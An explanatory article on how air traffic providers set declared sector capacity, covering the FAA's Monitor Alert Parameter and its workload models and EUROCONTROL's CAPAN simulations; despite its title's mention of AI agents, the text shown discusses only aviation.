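# Declared sector capacity and air traffic flow management, and whether AI agents could be limited the same way

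## What is a control sector, and why limit the traffic in it?

Air traffic control keeps aircraft safely apart and traffic moving. The agencies and companies that provide it (most countries have a single national provider) divide their airspace into blocks called sectors and put one controller or a small team in charge of each. A flight between two distant cities crosses several sectors, and each team keeps it apart from the other aircraft in its sector. Providers also set a figure for how much traffic each sector can take. When forecast traffic exceeds that figure, they may hold flights at their departure airports, space them further apart in the air or send them around the busy sector. This is called air traffic flow management (ATFM), and it matches demand to capacity, mostly before aircraft reach the congested area.

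Over busy land areas, a sector's declared capacity depends mostly on how much a controller can attend to. ATFM is unusual in setting this limit in advance, since many workplaces find out only afterwards that they have overloaded their staff. Air traffic providers estimate how much traffic a small team can safely handle, declare that estimate, and delay flights when demand exceeds it. The results depend largely on how well the declared capacity reflects controllers' actual workload and on who bears the delays.

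### The sector team

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs air traffic control in the United States. In *Team Position Responsibilities*, a section of the FAA's rules for controllers, "sector" means both the block of airspace and the team that works it.

An en route sector, which handles flights between airports, mostly at cruising height, has two main positions: the radar controller and the assisting controller. The radar controller watches the radar display and tells pilots by radio to climb, descend, turn or slow down. The assisting controller, whom the FAA calls the radar associate, telephones neighbouring sectors, keeps the flight data current and uses planning software to organise the traffic ahead. Both must ensure separation between aircraft. A third person can join as coordinator, and when traffic is light one controller may do everything. Under the FAA rule, the tasks are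 the same whether one, two or three people are working. Adding people divides the work but also adds a little more, because team members have to keep each other informed. For example, a radar associate who accepts a flight from a neighbouring sector must make sure that the radar controller knows at once.

A handoff passes a flight from one team to the next. Under the FAA's *Transfer of Radar Identification*, the controller who has the flight must complete the handoff before the aircraft crosses the boundary. The receiving controller checks that the target on the display is the right one and sets any conditions the aircraft must meet to enter safely before accepting. During and after the handoff, the first controller may not change the flight's path, altitude or speed without the other's spoken approval. The first controller must also resolve any potential conflict with other aircraft in the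 sector the flight is leaving before passing the pilot to the next radio frequency.

Under the rules, an aircraft needs the controller's consent to enter a sector, but that consent is hard to withhold from an aircraft in flight. An airliner cannot stop at the boundary, so if the controller refuses it, the neighbouring controller has to turn it away or make it circle in airspace that may be just as full. Refusal is therefore a last resort, and it is better to deal with excess traffic earlier, while the aircraft are still at the gate.

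### Why time runs out before space does

Controllers in most American and European en route airspace must keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Under that rule, a block of airspace 60 nautical miles square has room for 144 aircraft at a single altitude, each in the middle of its own five-mile square, and most sectors contain several altitudes. No team of controllers could handle close to that many. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, teaches a simple way to estimate how many a team can handle. The example in its *Traffic Management Model for Determining Sector Capacity* gives ten flights for a quarter of an hour.

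A sector can handle only as much traffic as its controller has time for. The draft of ICAO's *Asia/Pacific Regional Guidance for Assessment of Airport Capacity and Airspace Capacity* (2026) names controller workload as the key driver of capacity wherever traffic is dense and complex. Every flight adds some work, even if it is alone in the sector: answering the pilot's first call, giving clearances, updating the data and handing the flight off. Other work grows with the number of aircraft in the sector, because any two of them might come into conflict. Eight aircraft make 28 pairs, and sixteen make 120. Most pairs never come near each other, but someone still has to check that they won't. The controller also has to scan and plan, which an observer cannot time with a stopwatch.

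ANACNA (2024), the Italian controllers' association, timed the rest of the work in the control tower at Catania in Sicily. An arrival under instrument rules, the normal case for an airliner, took 69 seconds of work across the tower's three positions. A departure under visual rules, in which the pilot navigates by eye and often has no standard route, took 218 seconds. The association admits that its sample was small, and tower work differs from work in an en route sector, but the comparison still shows that one aircraft can take three times as much of controllers' time as another.

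Space does set the limit in some places. Over the oceans, beyond the reach of ground radar, controllers have to leave much larger gaps between aircraft, and better position reports raise capacity by allowing smaller ones. At an airport, a landing aircraft must be off the runway before the next one touches down, and each must keep clear of the turbulent wake of the one ahead, so capacity depends heavily on the airport's layout.

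### What providers mean by capacity

ICAO's standards define declared capacity as a measure of how much traffic the control system, or any part of it, can serve in normal operation. Providers state it as a count of the flights that enter a block of airspace over a set time, after allowing for weather, staff, equipment and anything else that affects the controller's workload. Under another ICAO rule, which ANACNA reprints, the number of aircraft under control must not exceed what the unit can safely handle in the prevailing circumstances, and the responsible authority should determine and declare that maximum.

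A sector that handles 40 flights an hour on an ordinary summer day will handle fewer in a thunderstorm or when two controllers are off sick. ICAO therefore distinguishes strategic capacity from operational capacity. Providers set the strategic capacity for a season or a year. The operational capacity starts at that value, and staff revise it as conditions change.

It is hard to say how many aircraft a controller can handle safely, because one aircraft over the limit causes no sudden failure. Providers leave a margin, often by treating a controller as fully loaded when countable tasks take 70 to 80 per cent of the available time. The simple method in the ICAO slides starts from 36 seconds of a controller's attention per flight, a figure from a formula that the FAA has since replaced. ICAO accepts that there is no universal rule for setting capacity. Some authorities rely on observation and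 the judgement of experienced controllers, and others use elaborate simulations. ICAO can only urge neighbouring authorities that handle the same traffic to keep their methods consistent.

The number is also used differently in different places. In the United States, the Monitor Alert Parameter (MAP) is the number of aircraft in a sector above which the FAA's traffic system raises an alert. Under the FAA's *Monitor Alert Parameter*, staff respond to the alert by analysing the expected traffic and recommending what to do, and traffic is not cut automatically. They may also raise or lower the value to suit the weather or the state of the equipment.

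### Counting entries and counting aircraft

Providers count the traffic in a sector in two ways. An entry count is the number of flights entering in a period, usually an hour. An occupancy count is the number inside at one time, and providers normally take it minute by minute, with an average over a longer stretch such as ten minutes. A result from queueing theory, Little's law, connects them:

average number inside = entry rate × average time inside

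Suppose 40 flights enter a sector in an hour and each stays for 12 minutes. Together they spend 480 aircraft-minutes there, which over 60 minutes averages 8 aircraft at a time. The law holds whatever the order or spacing of the arrivals, as long as the number of aircraft in the sector is not steadily rising or falling over the period.

If the 40 flights entered the sector at random times, the team would have twelve or more aircraft on the display for about six to seven minutes of the hour. Real traffic is not random, because airline schedules bunch it and controllers upstream space it out, so the actual peaks may be higher or lower.

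Two hours with the same entry count can therefore differ greatly in how many aircraft are in the sector at once. At 40 entries an hour, a sector that flights cross in 6 minutes holds 4 aircraft on average, and one that they cross in 18 minutes holds 12. A strong headwind or a detour keeps flights in the sector longer and puts more aircraft on the display without adding entries. Occupancy, however, doesn't reflect the work that comes with each flight regardless of how long it stays. A small sector with only a few aircraft can keep its team busy, since every flight brings a first call and two handoffs.

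Occupancy counts need accurate and frequent position data, which not every provider can feed into its flow management system. Where the data exist, ICAO suggests using short-period occupancy to judge whether an hour that exceeds its entry limit is still acceptable, and it often may be. If 45 flights enter 80 seconds apart and each stays for 12 minutes, the team never has more than about nine at once, which makes for a calmer hour than the one with 40 random arrivals.

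### The two central bodies

Relieving an overload in one sector usually requires action elsewhere, at an airport or in a sector several hundred miles upstream. The United States and Europe each have a central body to arrange it.

In the United States, the FAA's Air Traffic Control System Command Center runs national flow management. Under the FAA's *Traffic Management Initiatives*, a regional control centre may restrict traffic within its own area if delays stay under 15 minutes, and may directly ask a neighbouring facility for modest spacing between aircraft. Nearly every other restriction that one facility imposes on another needs the Command Center's approval. The requesting centre must describe the problem and the steps it has already taken or considered, and the Command Center records its reasons when it refuses.

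In Europe the Network Manager does this work. EUROCONTROL, an intergovernmental organisation for air traffic management, runs the Network Manager, whose flow management area covers 43 states, from Iceland to Armenia. *ATFCM Operations Manual* (Pierre, 2025), the Network Manager's handbook, describes a planning cycle that starts a week or more before the day of operations and ends with a review afterwards. Power is divided differently than in the American system. Flow managers in each national control centre, at what EUROCONTROL calls a Flow Management Position, agree measures with the Network Manager if they can. If they can't, the flow managers decide whether to limit traffic in their own sectors. The Network Manager remains responsible for measures that span several centres.

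### What they do about an overload

In both systems, delay is something to avoid. FAA policy is to use the least restrictive method available. Pierre first lists ways to get more out of the overloaded airspace, then ways to shift traffic to airspace with room, and finally ways to limit demand. However, the manual joins these groups with "and/or", so staff can combine them.

The mildest response is to accept the overload for a short time. Staff check the list of flights and may find that several will cause little work, perhaps because they cross only a corner of the sector, or that the peak will end in a few minutes.

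If it won't be, the supervisor can add a controller. ANACNA's figures from Catania give an idea of how much this helps. With 25 instrument flights an hour, the airport's declared capacity, a team of two could take another 6 visual flights before the busiest position exceeded the overload threshold, and a team of three could take another 16. Those are best-case figures, from simple traffic situations. An en route sector also has a bottleneck that extra staff do little to relieve, because one person, the radar controller, does most of the talking to the aircraft.

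The next step is to split the sector. Supervisors routinely merge sectors when traffic is thin and split them again when it returns. How much a split helps depends on where the sector is divided. Splitting the sector in the example above by altitude, with half the flights in each layer, gives each team 20 entries an hour and 4 aircraft on average. Splitting it halfway along the route also gives each team 4 aircraft on average, but all 40 flights pass through both halves, and each needs an extra handoff. Every split also needs a second team, so a control centre can keep splitting only while it has spare controllers and sectors worth dividing.

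What remains is to restrain demand. The main methods, most of them on the FAA's list, are these:

- Miles-in-trail: controllers keep a required distance between successive aircraft on a route or over a point.
- Metering: each aircraft gets a time to cross a point, instead of a distance behind the one ahead.
- Rerouting: flights take a different path from the one in their flight plan.
- Altitude capping: flights stay lower than the height they asked for until they are clear of the busy airspace.
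- Airborne holding: aircraft circle until there is room.
- Ground delay program: flights wait at their departure airports so that they arrive at a rate the destination can accept.
- Airspace flow program: flights wait on the ground in the same way, but for a congested block of airspace.
- Ground stop: departures to a place halt altogether. In the FAA's *Air Traffic Flow Management and Airspace Management*, this overrides every other measure.
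- Regulation: in Europe, the Network Manager limits the rate of flights into a sector or airport for a time and gives each affected flight a calculated take-off time (CTOT).
- Airport slots: at a congested airport, an airline needs permission months ahead to schedule a landing or take-off.

According to ANACNA, flow management applies only to flights under instrument rules, because those file plans in advance and visual flights are much harder to predict. At Catania it could therefore limit airliners to 25 an hour, but it did not count the light aircraft, each of which took two to three times as much work as an airliner.

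## How does the FAA set the number that triggers a sector alert?

In the United States, a decision to relieve a crowded sector normally starts with an alert, which means only that the sector may work less efficiently for a while. FAA policy treats the monitor alert parameter (MAP), the number of aircraft that triggers the alert, as a reason to pay attention and does not forbid a team from handling more. *Analyzing the Operational Capacity Effects of the Monitor Alert Paramater (MAP)*, a 2016 study of the FAA's Miami control centre by Hanson, Gulding and Afshar, also describes the MAP as a trigger rather than a set limit.

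The number still has to be about right. If it is too high, an overload can occur without warning, and if it is too low, staff respond to overloads that would not have happened and may delay flights the team could have handled. From 1995 to 2018 the FAA calculated the number with a one-line formula that anyone could check by hand. It now uses a computer model of controllers' tasks, and outsiders can see much less of how that works.

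### From forecast to alert

The Traffic Flow Management System (TFMS), the FAA's forecasting software, predicts traffic from airlines' filed flight plans, or from past flights where no plan exists yet. Each regional control centre has a traffic management unit, whose staff plan traffic flows but do not talk to aircraft. They must set the alert function to look at least an hour ahead, and the FAA recommends 1.5 to 2.5 hours. Under the FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014), an earlier edition of the same order, staff were to use the extra time for planning and act about an hour before the expected overload, after checking the forecast again.

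*A New Approach to Monitoring and Alerting Congestion in Airspace Sectors* (Gilbo, Smith and McKinney, 2014) describes how the software turned a forecast into an alert at the time. TFMS predicted how many aircraft would be in the sector during each minute. If the prediction for any minute exceeded the MAP, the software marked the whole quarter-hour containing that minute. For example, if a sector had a MAP of 15 and the forecast showed 16 aircraft at 12:06 but no more than 14 at any other minute, staff would see an alert from 12:00 to 12:15.

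Alerts are yellow or red, and sources disagree about the difference. Hanson and colleagues take yellow to mean that the forecast is close to the MAP and red that it is above it. Gilbo and colleagues write that the colour depends on the status of the flights, which TFMS classes as active if they are in the air and proposed if they have yet to leave. If so, red presumably means that active flights alone exceed the MAP, and yellow that the MAP is exceeded only when proposed flights are counted too. Gilbo and colleagues were working on the alert function itself, so their account probably deserves more weight. The FAA's order uses both colours without defining them.

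The traffic management unit must analyse both red and yellow alerts. It must notify the group of sectors concerned after every red alert, but after a yellow alert only if the analysis points to a loss of efficiency from abnormal operations. For each red alert, staff log the time, the analysis, any action taken and how the sector was staffed. They now keep the log for 45 days, up from 15 in 2014.

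If a sector triggers alerts at the same time every day and keeps needing restrictions, the centre has to look for a lasting remedy, such as new sector boundaries or different routes for some flights. If the centre cannot carry out the remedy alone, the problem goes to a regional office, which has 60 days from receiving the centre's report to send the Command Center a draft plan.

Most alerts don't have to cause delays. According to Hanson and colleagues, the milder responses are usually enough, and staff ask for traffic restrictions only in exceptional cases. The 2014 order advised using restrictions mainly for overloads lasting more than about five minutes, but the current version no longer includes that advice.

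That advice was hard to reconcile with an alert that a single minute could set off. Traffic managers complained to Gilbo and colleagues that one busy minute is a poor guide to a quarter-hour's work, and that the quarter-hour boundaries are arbitrary. They also found the alerts unstable. TFMS updated its forecast every minute, so near the threshold a change of one or two flights could switch an alert on, off and on again. In an earlier report, *New Ways of Looking at Sector Demand and Sector Alerts*, Gilbo and Smith (2011) attribute much of this instability to errors in predicting when each flight will enter the sector.

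Gilbo and colleagues proposed issuing an alert only when several overloaded minutes fall close together. Under one version, an alert needs at least three overloaded minutes and ends after three normal ones in a row. They tested nine versions on forecasts for 31 sectors over 14 days in 2009 and 2010. The existing rule produced 17,610 minutes of alerts, and the alternatives produced between 2,075 and 4,496. Some of that drop is automatic, because the existing rule could only issue alerts in blocks of fifteen minutes. The comparison also didn't measure workload, so it can't show whether it was safe to drop those alerts.

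### Thirty-six seconds per flight

The formula the FAA adopted in 1995 needed one measurement, the average time flights spend in the sector, and assumed that every flight takes up 36 seconds of a controller's time. Vern Payne, who answered questions about the FAA's methods at a workshop recorded in ICAO's *Airspace Capacity* (2025), said the 36-second figure came from observers who sat behind controllers with stopwatches.

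Welch, Cho and colleagues (2013), in *Sector Workload Model for Benefits Analysis and Convective Weather Capacity Prediction*, reconstructed the reasoning behind the rule. Suppose N aircraft are in a sector and each stays for T seconds on average. By Little's law, N / T aircraft enter every second. If each one costs 36 seconds of work, the share of the controller's time that they use up is:

workload = 36 × N / T

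The sector is full when that share reaches 1, so:

N = T / 36

The MAP is five-thirds of the crossing time in minutes, so if flights take six minutes to cross a sector (T = 360 seconds), the MAP is 10. The FAA printed the rounded results in a table that ran from 5 aircraft at 3 minutes to 18 aircraft at 11 minutes, and it capped the MAP at 18 for longer crossing times. Welch and colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory attribute the cap to operational experience, which showed that beyond about ten minutes, the number of aircraft a team can safely handle stops rising in proportion to crossing time. Centres could then raise or lower the result by up to three, or by more if the traffic management unit and representatives of the controllers' area agreed.

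The MAP is a count of aircraft present at one time, but for most of the table the formula effectively limits the rate at which aircraft enter the sector. Ten aircraft staying six minutes each and fifteen staying nine minutes each both amount to 100 flights an hour, or one every 36 seconds. The limit applies to the number of aircraft in the sector only when the cap of 18 takes over.

This double meaning has caused some confusion. A participant in the ICAO workshop asked whether the result of the simple formula could be multiplied by four to get an hourly capacity, and Payne said yes. For the six-minute sector, that gives 40 flights an hour, because this calculation treats the ten as the number of flights allowed in a quarter of an hour. In TFMS, the ten is the number allowed in the sector at once, which permits 100 an hour at the peak. A steady hourly rate ought to be lower than a peak one,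 but a provider that borrows the formula should know that the two interpretations differ by a factor of 2.5.

The MAP is high for a peak count. The sector described earlier, with 40 entries an hour and 12-minute crossings, averages 8 aircraft but would have a MAP of 18. Welch and colleagues found that only about a tenth of en route sectors ever operate at the formula's limit. Most of those are near busy airports, where the controllers are highly skilled.

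The formula's main weakness is that it uses the same 36 seconds of controller time for every flight. Two merging streams need far more attention than aircraft following one another at the same altitude, so the formula can set the trigger too high for a complicated sector and too low for a simple one. Hanson and colleagues attribute the fixed figure to a lack of data, since crossing times were easy to get but the controller's time per flight was not. The formula also has no term for how many controllers are on duty. A headwind, which keeps aircraft in the sector longer, would raise the calculated MAP, even though the team would have to watch each aircraft for the extra minutes.

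### What Miami did with the formula

Hanson and colleagues recalculated the MAPs for Miami's control centre from the tracks of 779,095 flights through 42 sectors in five months of 2015. The FAA's instructions called for average crossing times between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. over one working week, but did not specify which week. Across seven ordinary weeks in October and November, the MAP calculated for a sector varied by 1.9 aircraft on average and by as much as 4.6.

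The instructions also left open how to treat flights that only clip a corner of the sector. Leaving out flights that stayed less than a minute raised the result by 1.0 on average and by 3.3 in one sector. Together, the two choices could change the result by most of the three aircraft that the FAA allowed as an adjustment, and nobody had to justify either choice.

Averages were a poor summary of some sectors. In Sector 3 the average crossing took 15.5 minutes, but half the flights were through in 10.4, because a minority of very long flights pulled the average up. The study compared the formula's result with the MAP that the Miami centre had published. These are the figures for five sectors in one October week:

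| Sector | Average crossing (min) | Median crossing (min) | Calculated MAP | Published MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.5 | 10.4 | 18 | 10 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 5.0 | 16.5 | 14 |
| 19 | 16.0 | 18.3 | 18 | 18 |
| 43 | 24.6 | 25.6 | 18 | 19 |
| 46 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 10.6 | 15 |

Miami had cut the number for Sector 3 almost in half and raised the number for Sector 46 by more than four aircraft. Hanson and colleagues suggest that this is because traffic in Sector 46 is more uniform. Most flights through it take about the same time, which makes them predictable, whereas Sector 3 mixes flights that leave within three minutes with others that stay for nearly half an hour. The study's longer, 20-week comparison listed nine sectors, of which three had published values well above the formula's result, three were close to it and three were well below. Hanson and colleagues conclude that Miami's staff knew the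 formula's faults and had already corrected for them.

That is plausible, but Hanson and colleagues couldn't confirm it, because they had no record of why Miami chose its numbers and no separate measure of controllers' workload to check them against. A raised MAP also produces fewer alerts, so it could reflect either an easy sector or a wish for fewer warnings. The comparison does show that the published MAP depended a good deal on local judgement and that the formula served as a first guess.

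In *Simplified Dynamic Density Based Capacity Estimation*, Lai and Zelinski simulated 46,811 flights from a busy day in April 2005 under several ways of setting sector limits. With unlimited airport capacity, the average delay per delayed flight was 4.15 minutes under the unadjusted formula and 2.59 minutes under the published MAPs, which ranged from 9 to 25 rather than the table's 5 to 18. Local staff had evidently raised the limits where the formula would have delayed traffic unnecessarily, or at least where they were willing to accept more. The simulation measured delay, not workload, so it doesn't show that the higher limits were safe.

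Hanson and colleagues also could not work out how much delay the MAP had caused, because the FAA did not record delays below the level of the centre or archive the forecasts that had prompted staff to act. Traffic managers told them that staff seldom changed the value in TFMS when conditions changed, even when they had privately lowered their threshold. The researchers advised the FAA to weigh costs against benefits before paying for a new formula, since the centres seemed to have made the necessary corrections.

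### Counting the other work

Welch and colleagues had meanwhile built a fuller model. It adds up four shares of the team's time:

workload = B + r × N / P + h × N / T + c × N² / Q

N and T are again the number of aircraft and their average crossing time.

- B is background work, which is the same whatever the traffic. The team set it at a tenth of the available time.
- The second term covers recurring tasks such as monitoring and steering aircraft. Each aircraft needs r seconds of this work every P seconds.
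- The third term is handoffs, at h seconds per flight. It is the only kind of work in the 1995 formula.
- The last term is conflicts. The number of pairs grows with the square of N, and aircraft meet less often in a larger volume of airspace, Q. The factor c reflects how fast aircraft close on each other, how much separation they need, how many are climbing or descending, and how long a conflict takes to resolve.

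A sector reaches capacity when the total hits a fixed limit on workload.

The team fitted these values to traffic data instead of timing controllers. It took the ten busiest days of 2007 at each of the 20 en route centres, 9,170 sector-days in all, and searched for the values that put the model's capacity at or just above the highest aircraft count that busy sectors had reached. The best fit was 14 seconds for a handoff and 9 seconds of recurring work per aircraft every ten minutes.

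With those values and ten aircraft in the six-minute sector, background work takes 10 per cent of the team's time, recurring tasks 15 per cent and handoffs 39 per cent. The total is 64 per cent before any conflicts, whereas the old formula gives 100 per cent for handoffs alone. The 36 seconds therefore looks more like an allowance for all the work a flight brings than a measure of handoff work.

A single allowance can't suit sectors of every size. Recurring work per aircraft does not shrink when flights stay longer, and on these values it exceeds handoff work once crossings last more than about 15.5 minutes. A formula that counts only handoffs will therefore overestimate the capacity of large sectors. It also overestimates the capacity of small ones, where aircraft meet more often and conflicts become the main source of work. Welch and colleagues found that the MAPs in use consistently overestimated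 the safe capacity of dense sectors smaller than about 8,000 cubic nautical miles. The most common size is about 10,000. In the model, a sector can handle at most about 50 flights an hour at 2,000 cubic nautical miles, 120 at 5,000 and 70 at 80,000. The old formula gives 100 for every sector with crossing times of up to 11 minutes.

The new model fit the traffic records much more closely. Its capacity estimates averaged 5.6 aircraft above the day's peak, compared with 17 for the old formula refitted to the same data. It matched the peak exactly 415 times, while the refitted formula did so 47 times. Welch and colleagues still consider the old formula accurate for most sectors.

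Their claim that the quality of the fit confirms that workload determines sector capacity seems too strong. About 95 per cent of the peaks fell at or below the model's capacity, but the researchers had tuned the scoring to reach that percentage. The peaks also came from a system that was already using MAPs to hold traffic down, so they show what controllers handled under the old limits, not how much they could have handled. The fit was noticeably worse for sectors with many climbing and descending aircraft, and the researchers planned to add a term for them.

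Another weakness is that the model's capacity estimate can be right while its estimates of the work that limits the sector are wrong, because different combinations of values give almost the same capacity. Moving along the range of near-best fits changed average capacity by only 2 per cent, but it cut the estimated conflict work by 34 per cent and raised the handoff work by 24 per cent.

The reason matters when the FAA considers buying new equipment. Welch (2015) warns that relying on the old rule, which considers only one kind of work, can lead to false conclusions about the equipment's benefits. If handoffs were the only work, a tool that halved the time spent on conflicts would add no capacity, and one that halved handoff time would double it.

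### The MITRE model

The FAA got the replacement from the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that runs a research centre for the agency. MITRE had been working on the problem since the early 2000s. According to the National Academies' *Study Charge and Background*, its model was designed to estimate sector capacity, and the FAA then had it adapted to estimate how many controllers each sector needs. The agency has used the results in its staffing plans since 2007.

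The model replays past traffic through a sector and adds up the time the controller needs for the tasks that each event creates. The controller has to accept a handoff when a flight enters, and has to make checks and give a clearance when it changes altitude or heading. A sector with complicated traffic therefore reaches its maximum with fewer flights than one with simple traffic. *Workload-Based Capacity for Air Traffic Management*, a paper on MITRE's work, describes how the team set a workload threshold and used it to convert task time into capacity. MITRE calibrated the model with observations in the field and in a laboratory, and checked how many of a controller's tasks it covered.

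The FAA's *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* (2018), a notice to its facilities, replaced the table of crossing times from 26 November 2018, and the change became part of the permanent order in February 2019. According to the notice, the FAA changed the method because the old one did not account for the workload and complexity of particular sectors or for changes in them over time, and because it covered only single sectors, although supervisors often merge them. The notice credits the new method to the FAA and MITRE but does not specify whether it is the model that the National Academies reviewed or a successor.

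A national model now sets the baseline Monitor Alert Parameter (MAP) for each sector. A centre can change a baseline only if its traffic management unit and the controllers' area agree and the reason is put in writing. Centres used to be able to change it by up to three aircraft without that agreement. Staff who adjust the value on the day must tell the Command Center. In 2014 they could not raise it above the baseline or the documented local value, but the current order has no such limit.

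According to Payne's answers at the ICAO workshop, the model uses 365 days of data, which avoids having to choose a week. It produces values for the common combinations of sectors, and the FAA applies it to the airspace around airports as well as to en route sectors, with different numbers of flights in each category.

Several participants asked why the FAA treats a controller as fully loaded at 90 per cent of working time when other countries use 60 or 70. Payne accepted the figure and attributed it to automation. He said American software does much of the work of coordinating flight plans and transferring communications, which leaves controllers more time to keep aircraft apart. But he also said that the national methods count different elements of the work, which makes the percentages hard to compare. A model that counts nearly everything a controller does can use a high threshold and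 still leave as much slack as one that counts less and stops at 70 per cent. Whether the FAA's model leaves that much slack depends on which tasks it counts.

Neither the notice nor the current order gives that list, the time allowed for each task, the 90 per cent threshold or any comparison of the new MAPs with the old ones. Hanson and colleagues could recalculate Miami's values from flight tracks and a ten-line table, but an outsider could not do the same from the FAA's current order. The notice calls the new method the "initial phase" of improving the alert function, but neither document specifies whether one busy minute still sets off an alert for a whole quarter-hour.

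## How do European providers arrive at a declared capacity?

European providers work with two capacity figures for a sector. *Pessimistic Sector Capacity Estimation* (Flynn, Benkouar and Christien, 2003) expresses both as flights entering the sector in an hour. It defines the calculated capacity, which an analyst estimates, as the most flights a team can take without exceeding a fixed overload threshold. The declared capacity is the provider's own assessment, which it gives the Network Manager to protect the sector.

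A provider may declare more or less than the capacity it calculates. The choice has more direct consequences than in the United States, where the MAP only triggers an alert. European flow managers also use judgement, but when they restrict a sector, they normally start from the declared figure to decide how many flights to let in. If the declared figure is too low, flights wait on the ground unnecessarily.

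### The CAPAN simulation

EUROCONTROL calculates capacity with CAPAN, the ATC Capacity Analyser, which it offers to its member states free of charge. Russo's *EUROCONTROL NM CAPAN Methodology* describes CAPAN as a dedicated version of the RAMS simulator.

Analysts begin with a traffic sample, typically one day's flights, that represents the usual flows through the sector. EUROCONTROL's archive has three versions of each day: the flights as airlines last filed them, the flights after flow restrictions, and the flights as aircraft actually flew them. The choice of version probably matters, because flow restrictions remove some of the traffic peaks. The analysts then add the sector boundaries, the routes and data on how fast each type of aircraft flies and climbs.

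The simulator runs a full day of traffic in much less than a day. According to ICAO, analysts normally run it 25 times and vary the entry times and aircraft performance in each run, so that a coincidence in the sample doesn't distort the result. If the sample has too little traffic to fill the sector, they clone flights in proportion to the existing traffic until the sector is busy enough.

During each run, events such as a sector entry, a change of level or a possible conflict trigger tasks. Each task has a set duration, which the simulator charges to the executive controller (the European name for the radar controller), to the planning controller who assists, or to both. Zenner (2025), in a EUROCONTROL presentation, reproduces the log of one flight that arrived from oceanic airspace and crossed two sectors. In the first sector, the executive controller's tasks were:

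- 5 seconds to check for conflicts
- 10 seconds for the pilot's first call
- 18 seconds of extra radio work because the flight came from the ocean
- 10 seconds for the last call
- 3 seconds to propose the transfer to the next sector

That makes 46 seconds, and the planning controller spent another 28. The second sector took more work, 53 seconds for the executive controller and 36 for the planning controller, mainly because the aircraft received a new clearance and the pilot reported reaching a level. The flight was in that sector for only about 11 minutes, compared with about 27 in the first.

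The simulator adds up the seconds each controller works in an hour, repeats this for hours starting one minute apart, and averages the results across the runs. A sector reaches capacity when a controller's total comes to 42 minutes, or 70 per cent of the hour. If every flight took the executive controller 53 seconds, the sector would reach capacity at about 47 flights an hour. Conflicts between aircraft add work, so the actual figure is usually lower.

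### What the other 30 per cent is for

The 70 per cent covers only the work that the simulator counts. Zenner's log has no entry for watching the radar screen, even though the flight was on it for 27 minutes in the first sector alone. EUROCONTROL reserves the remaining 18 minutes of the hour for such tasks and for general recuperation, according to its explanation, which ANACNA reprints.

An older method called DORATASK estimated part of this hidden work, according to the ICAO description that ANACNA also reprints. Analysts counted the flight strips (the slips on which controllers record each flight) that a controller had to check against each new arrival, and multiplied that number by a time per check. Nobody could observe how long the thinking took, so they calculated the time per check when they calibrated the model. CAPAN makes no such estimate and leaves the planning and monitoring inside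 the 18 minutes.

EUROCONTROL settled on 70 per cent by experiment. Russo says analysts fine-tuned the rules linking events to tasks during the first CAPAN studies, alongside several real-time simulations in which controllers handled simulated traffic at normal speed. Like the FAA's 90 per cent, the threshold therefore means little apart from the list of tasks it was set for.

Providers can change the tasks and their durations to suit their equipment and procedures. This makes each simulation more realistic, but two countries that both use 70 per cent may not be measuring quite the same work.

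ICAO considers that this kind of simulation measures task load rather than workload, because a simulator has none of a controller's judgement. EUROCONTROL tries to compensate by involving serving controllers who work the sector. At least two from each unit generally work with two simulation experts throughout a study. The controllers first explain the traffic flows and procedures to the experts. Later they check the simulated flight paths, correct the tasks and durations, and review the preliminary results. ICAO calls their involvement fundamental but accepts that it makes the process long and complex. It also gives controllers a say in a result they may have to work under.

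### Two ways to read a capacity off the simulation

The simulation gives a workload for every hour of the day, and analysts have two ways of turning those hours into one capacity.

With the peak-hour method, providers find the hour with the most work. If the executive or planning controller's workload in that hour is exactly 70 per cent, the capacity is the number of flights that entered the sector in that hour. Otherwise they add or remove flights, keeping the same mix of aircraft, routes and timing, until the workload reaches 70 per cent.

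With the regression method, they plot the workload of every hour against its number of entries, fit a curve through the points and read off the number of flights at which the curve crosses 70 per cent. Zenner gives the curve for one sector, from a simulation of 510 flights on a day in August 2010:

workload (%) = 1.1526 × N + 0.0163 × N²

N is the number of entries in an hour. The first term comes to about 41 seconds per flight, regardless of traffic. The second grows with the square of N, as the number of aircraft pairs does, and makes up about a third of the total when the sector is full. The workload is 30 per cent at 20 flights an hour and 72 per cent at 40. It crosses the threshold at about 39 flights, within the range of 35 to 41 marked on Zenner's chart.

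The two methods disagree because the same number of flights can create very different amounts of work. Flynn and colleagues use a simplified formula that shows how:

seconds of work = 43 × flights + 70 × crossing conflicts + 10 × other conflicts + 15 × level changes

Forty flights with no conflicts and no level changes take 1,720 seconds of the controller's time, or 48 per cent of an hour. If 20 of them change level and there are 8 crossing conflicts, the total is 2,580 seconds, or 72 per cent, and the controller is overloaded.

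The regression treats easy and difficult hours alike, so it gives the capacity for traffic of average difficulty. The peak-hour method tends to give a lower number because the busiest hour is usually also the most complex, but it gives a higher one if that hour happens to contain many simple flights. The regression is also inaccurate on days when the sector never gets busy. The points then lie almost on a straight line, and extending that line to 70 per cent misses the extra work that conflicts would bring.

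Flynn and colleagues objected to averaging because controllers are responsible for safety and have to expect the worse case. They tried two stricter regressions. One discards every point below the first curve and fits a new curve to the remaining, harder cases. The other keeps only the three smallest flight counts at each workload level. In one Maastricht sector, hours with a workload of 50 to 55 per cent had from 29 to 51 flights. The stricter methods cut that sector's calculated capacity from 51 to 47 and 42.

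### Fourteen sectors at Maastricht

EUROCONTROL itself runs the Maastricht centre, which controls high-altitude traffic over the Low Countries and north-west Germany. Flynn and colleagues compared the methods on 14 of its sectors, using traffic from 4 July 2001. These are the results for six of the sectors, in flights entering per hour. The fourth column is the average of the two strict regressions.

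| Sector | Regression | Peak hour | Strict average | Declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDYCOHI | 49 | 42 | 44 | 33 |
| EBMALNL | 51 | 45 | 46 | 40 |
| EDYYMNS | 51 | 44 | 45 | 45 |
| EBMAWSL | 50 | 45 | 46 | 50 |
| EDYSOLO | 45 | 46 | 43 | 44 |
| EDYYRHR (Ruhr) | 45 | 45 | 41 | 45 |

The regression gave a higher capacity than the peak-hour method in 12 of the 14 sectors, and the difference averaged between four and five flights an hour. This difference mostly reflects how much the difficulty of the traffic varies over the day. The gap between the calculated and declared capacities depends on the provider's judgement and varies widely between sectors.

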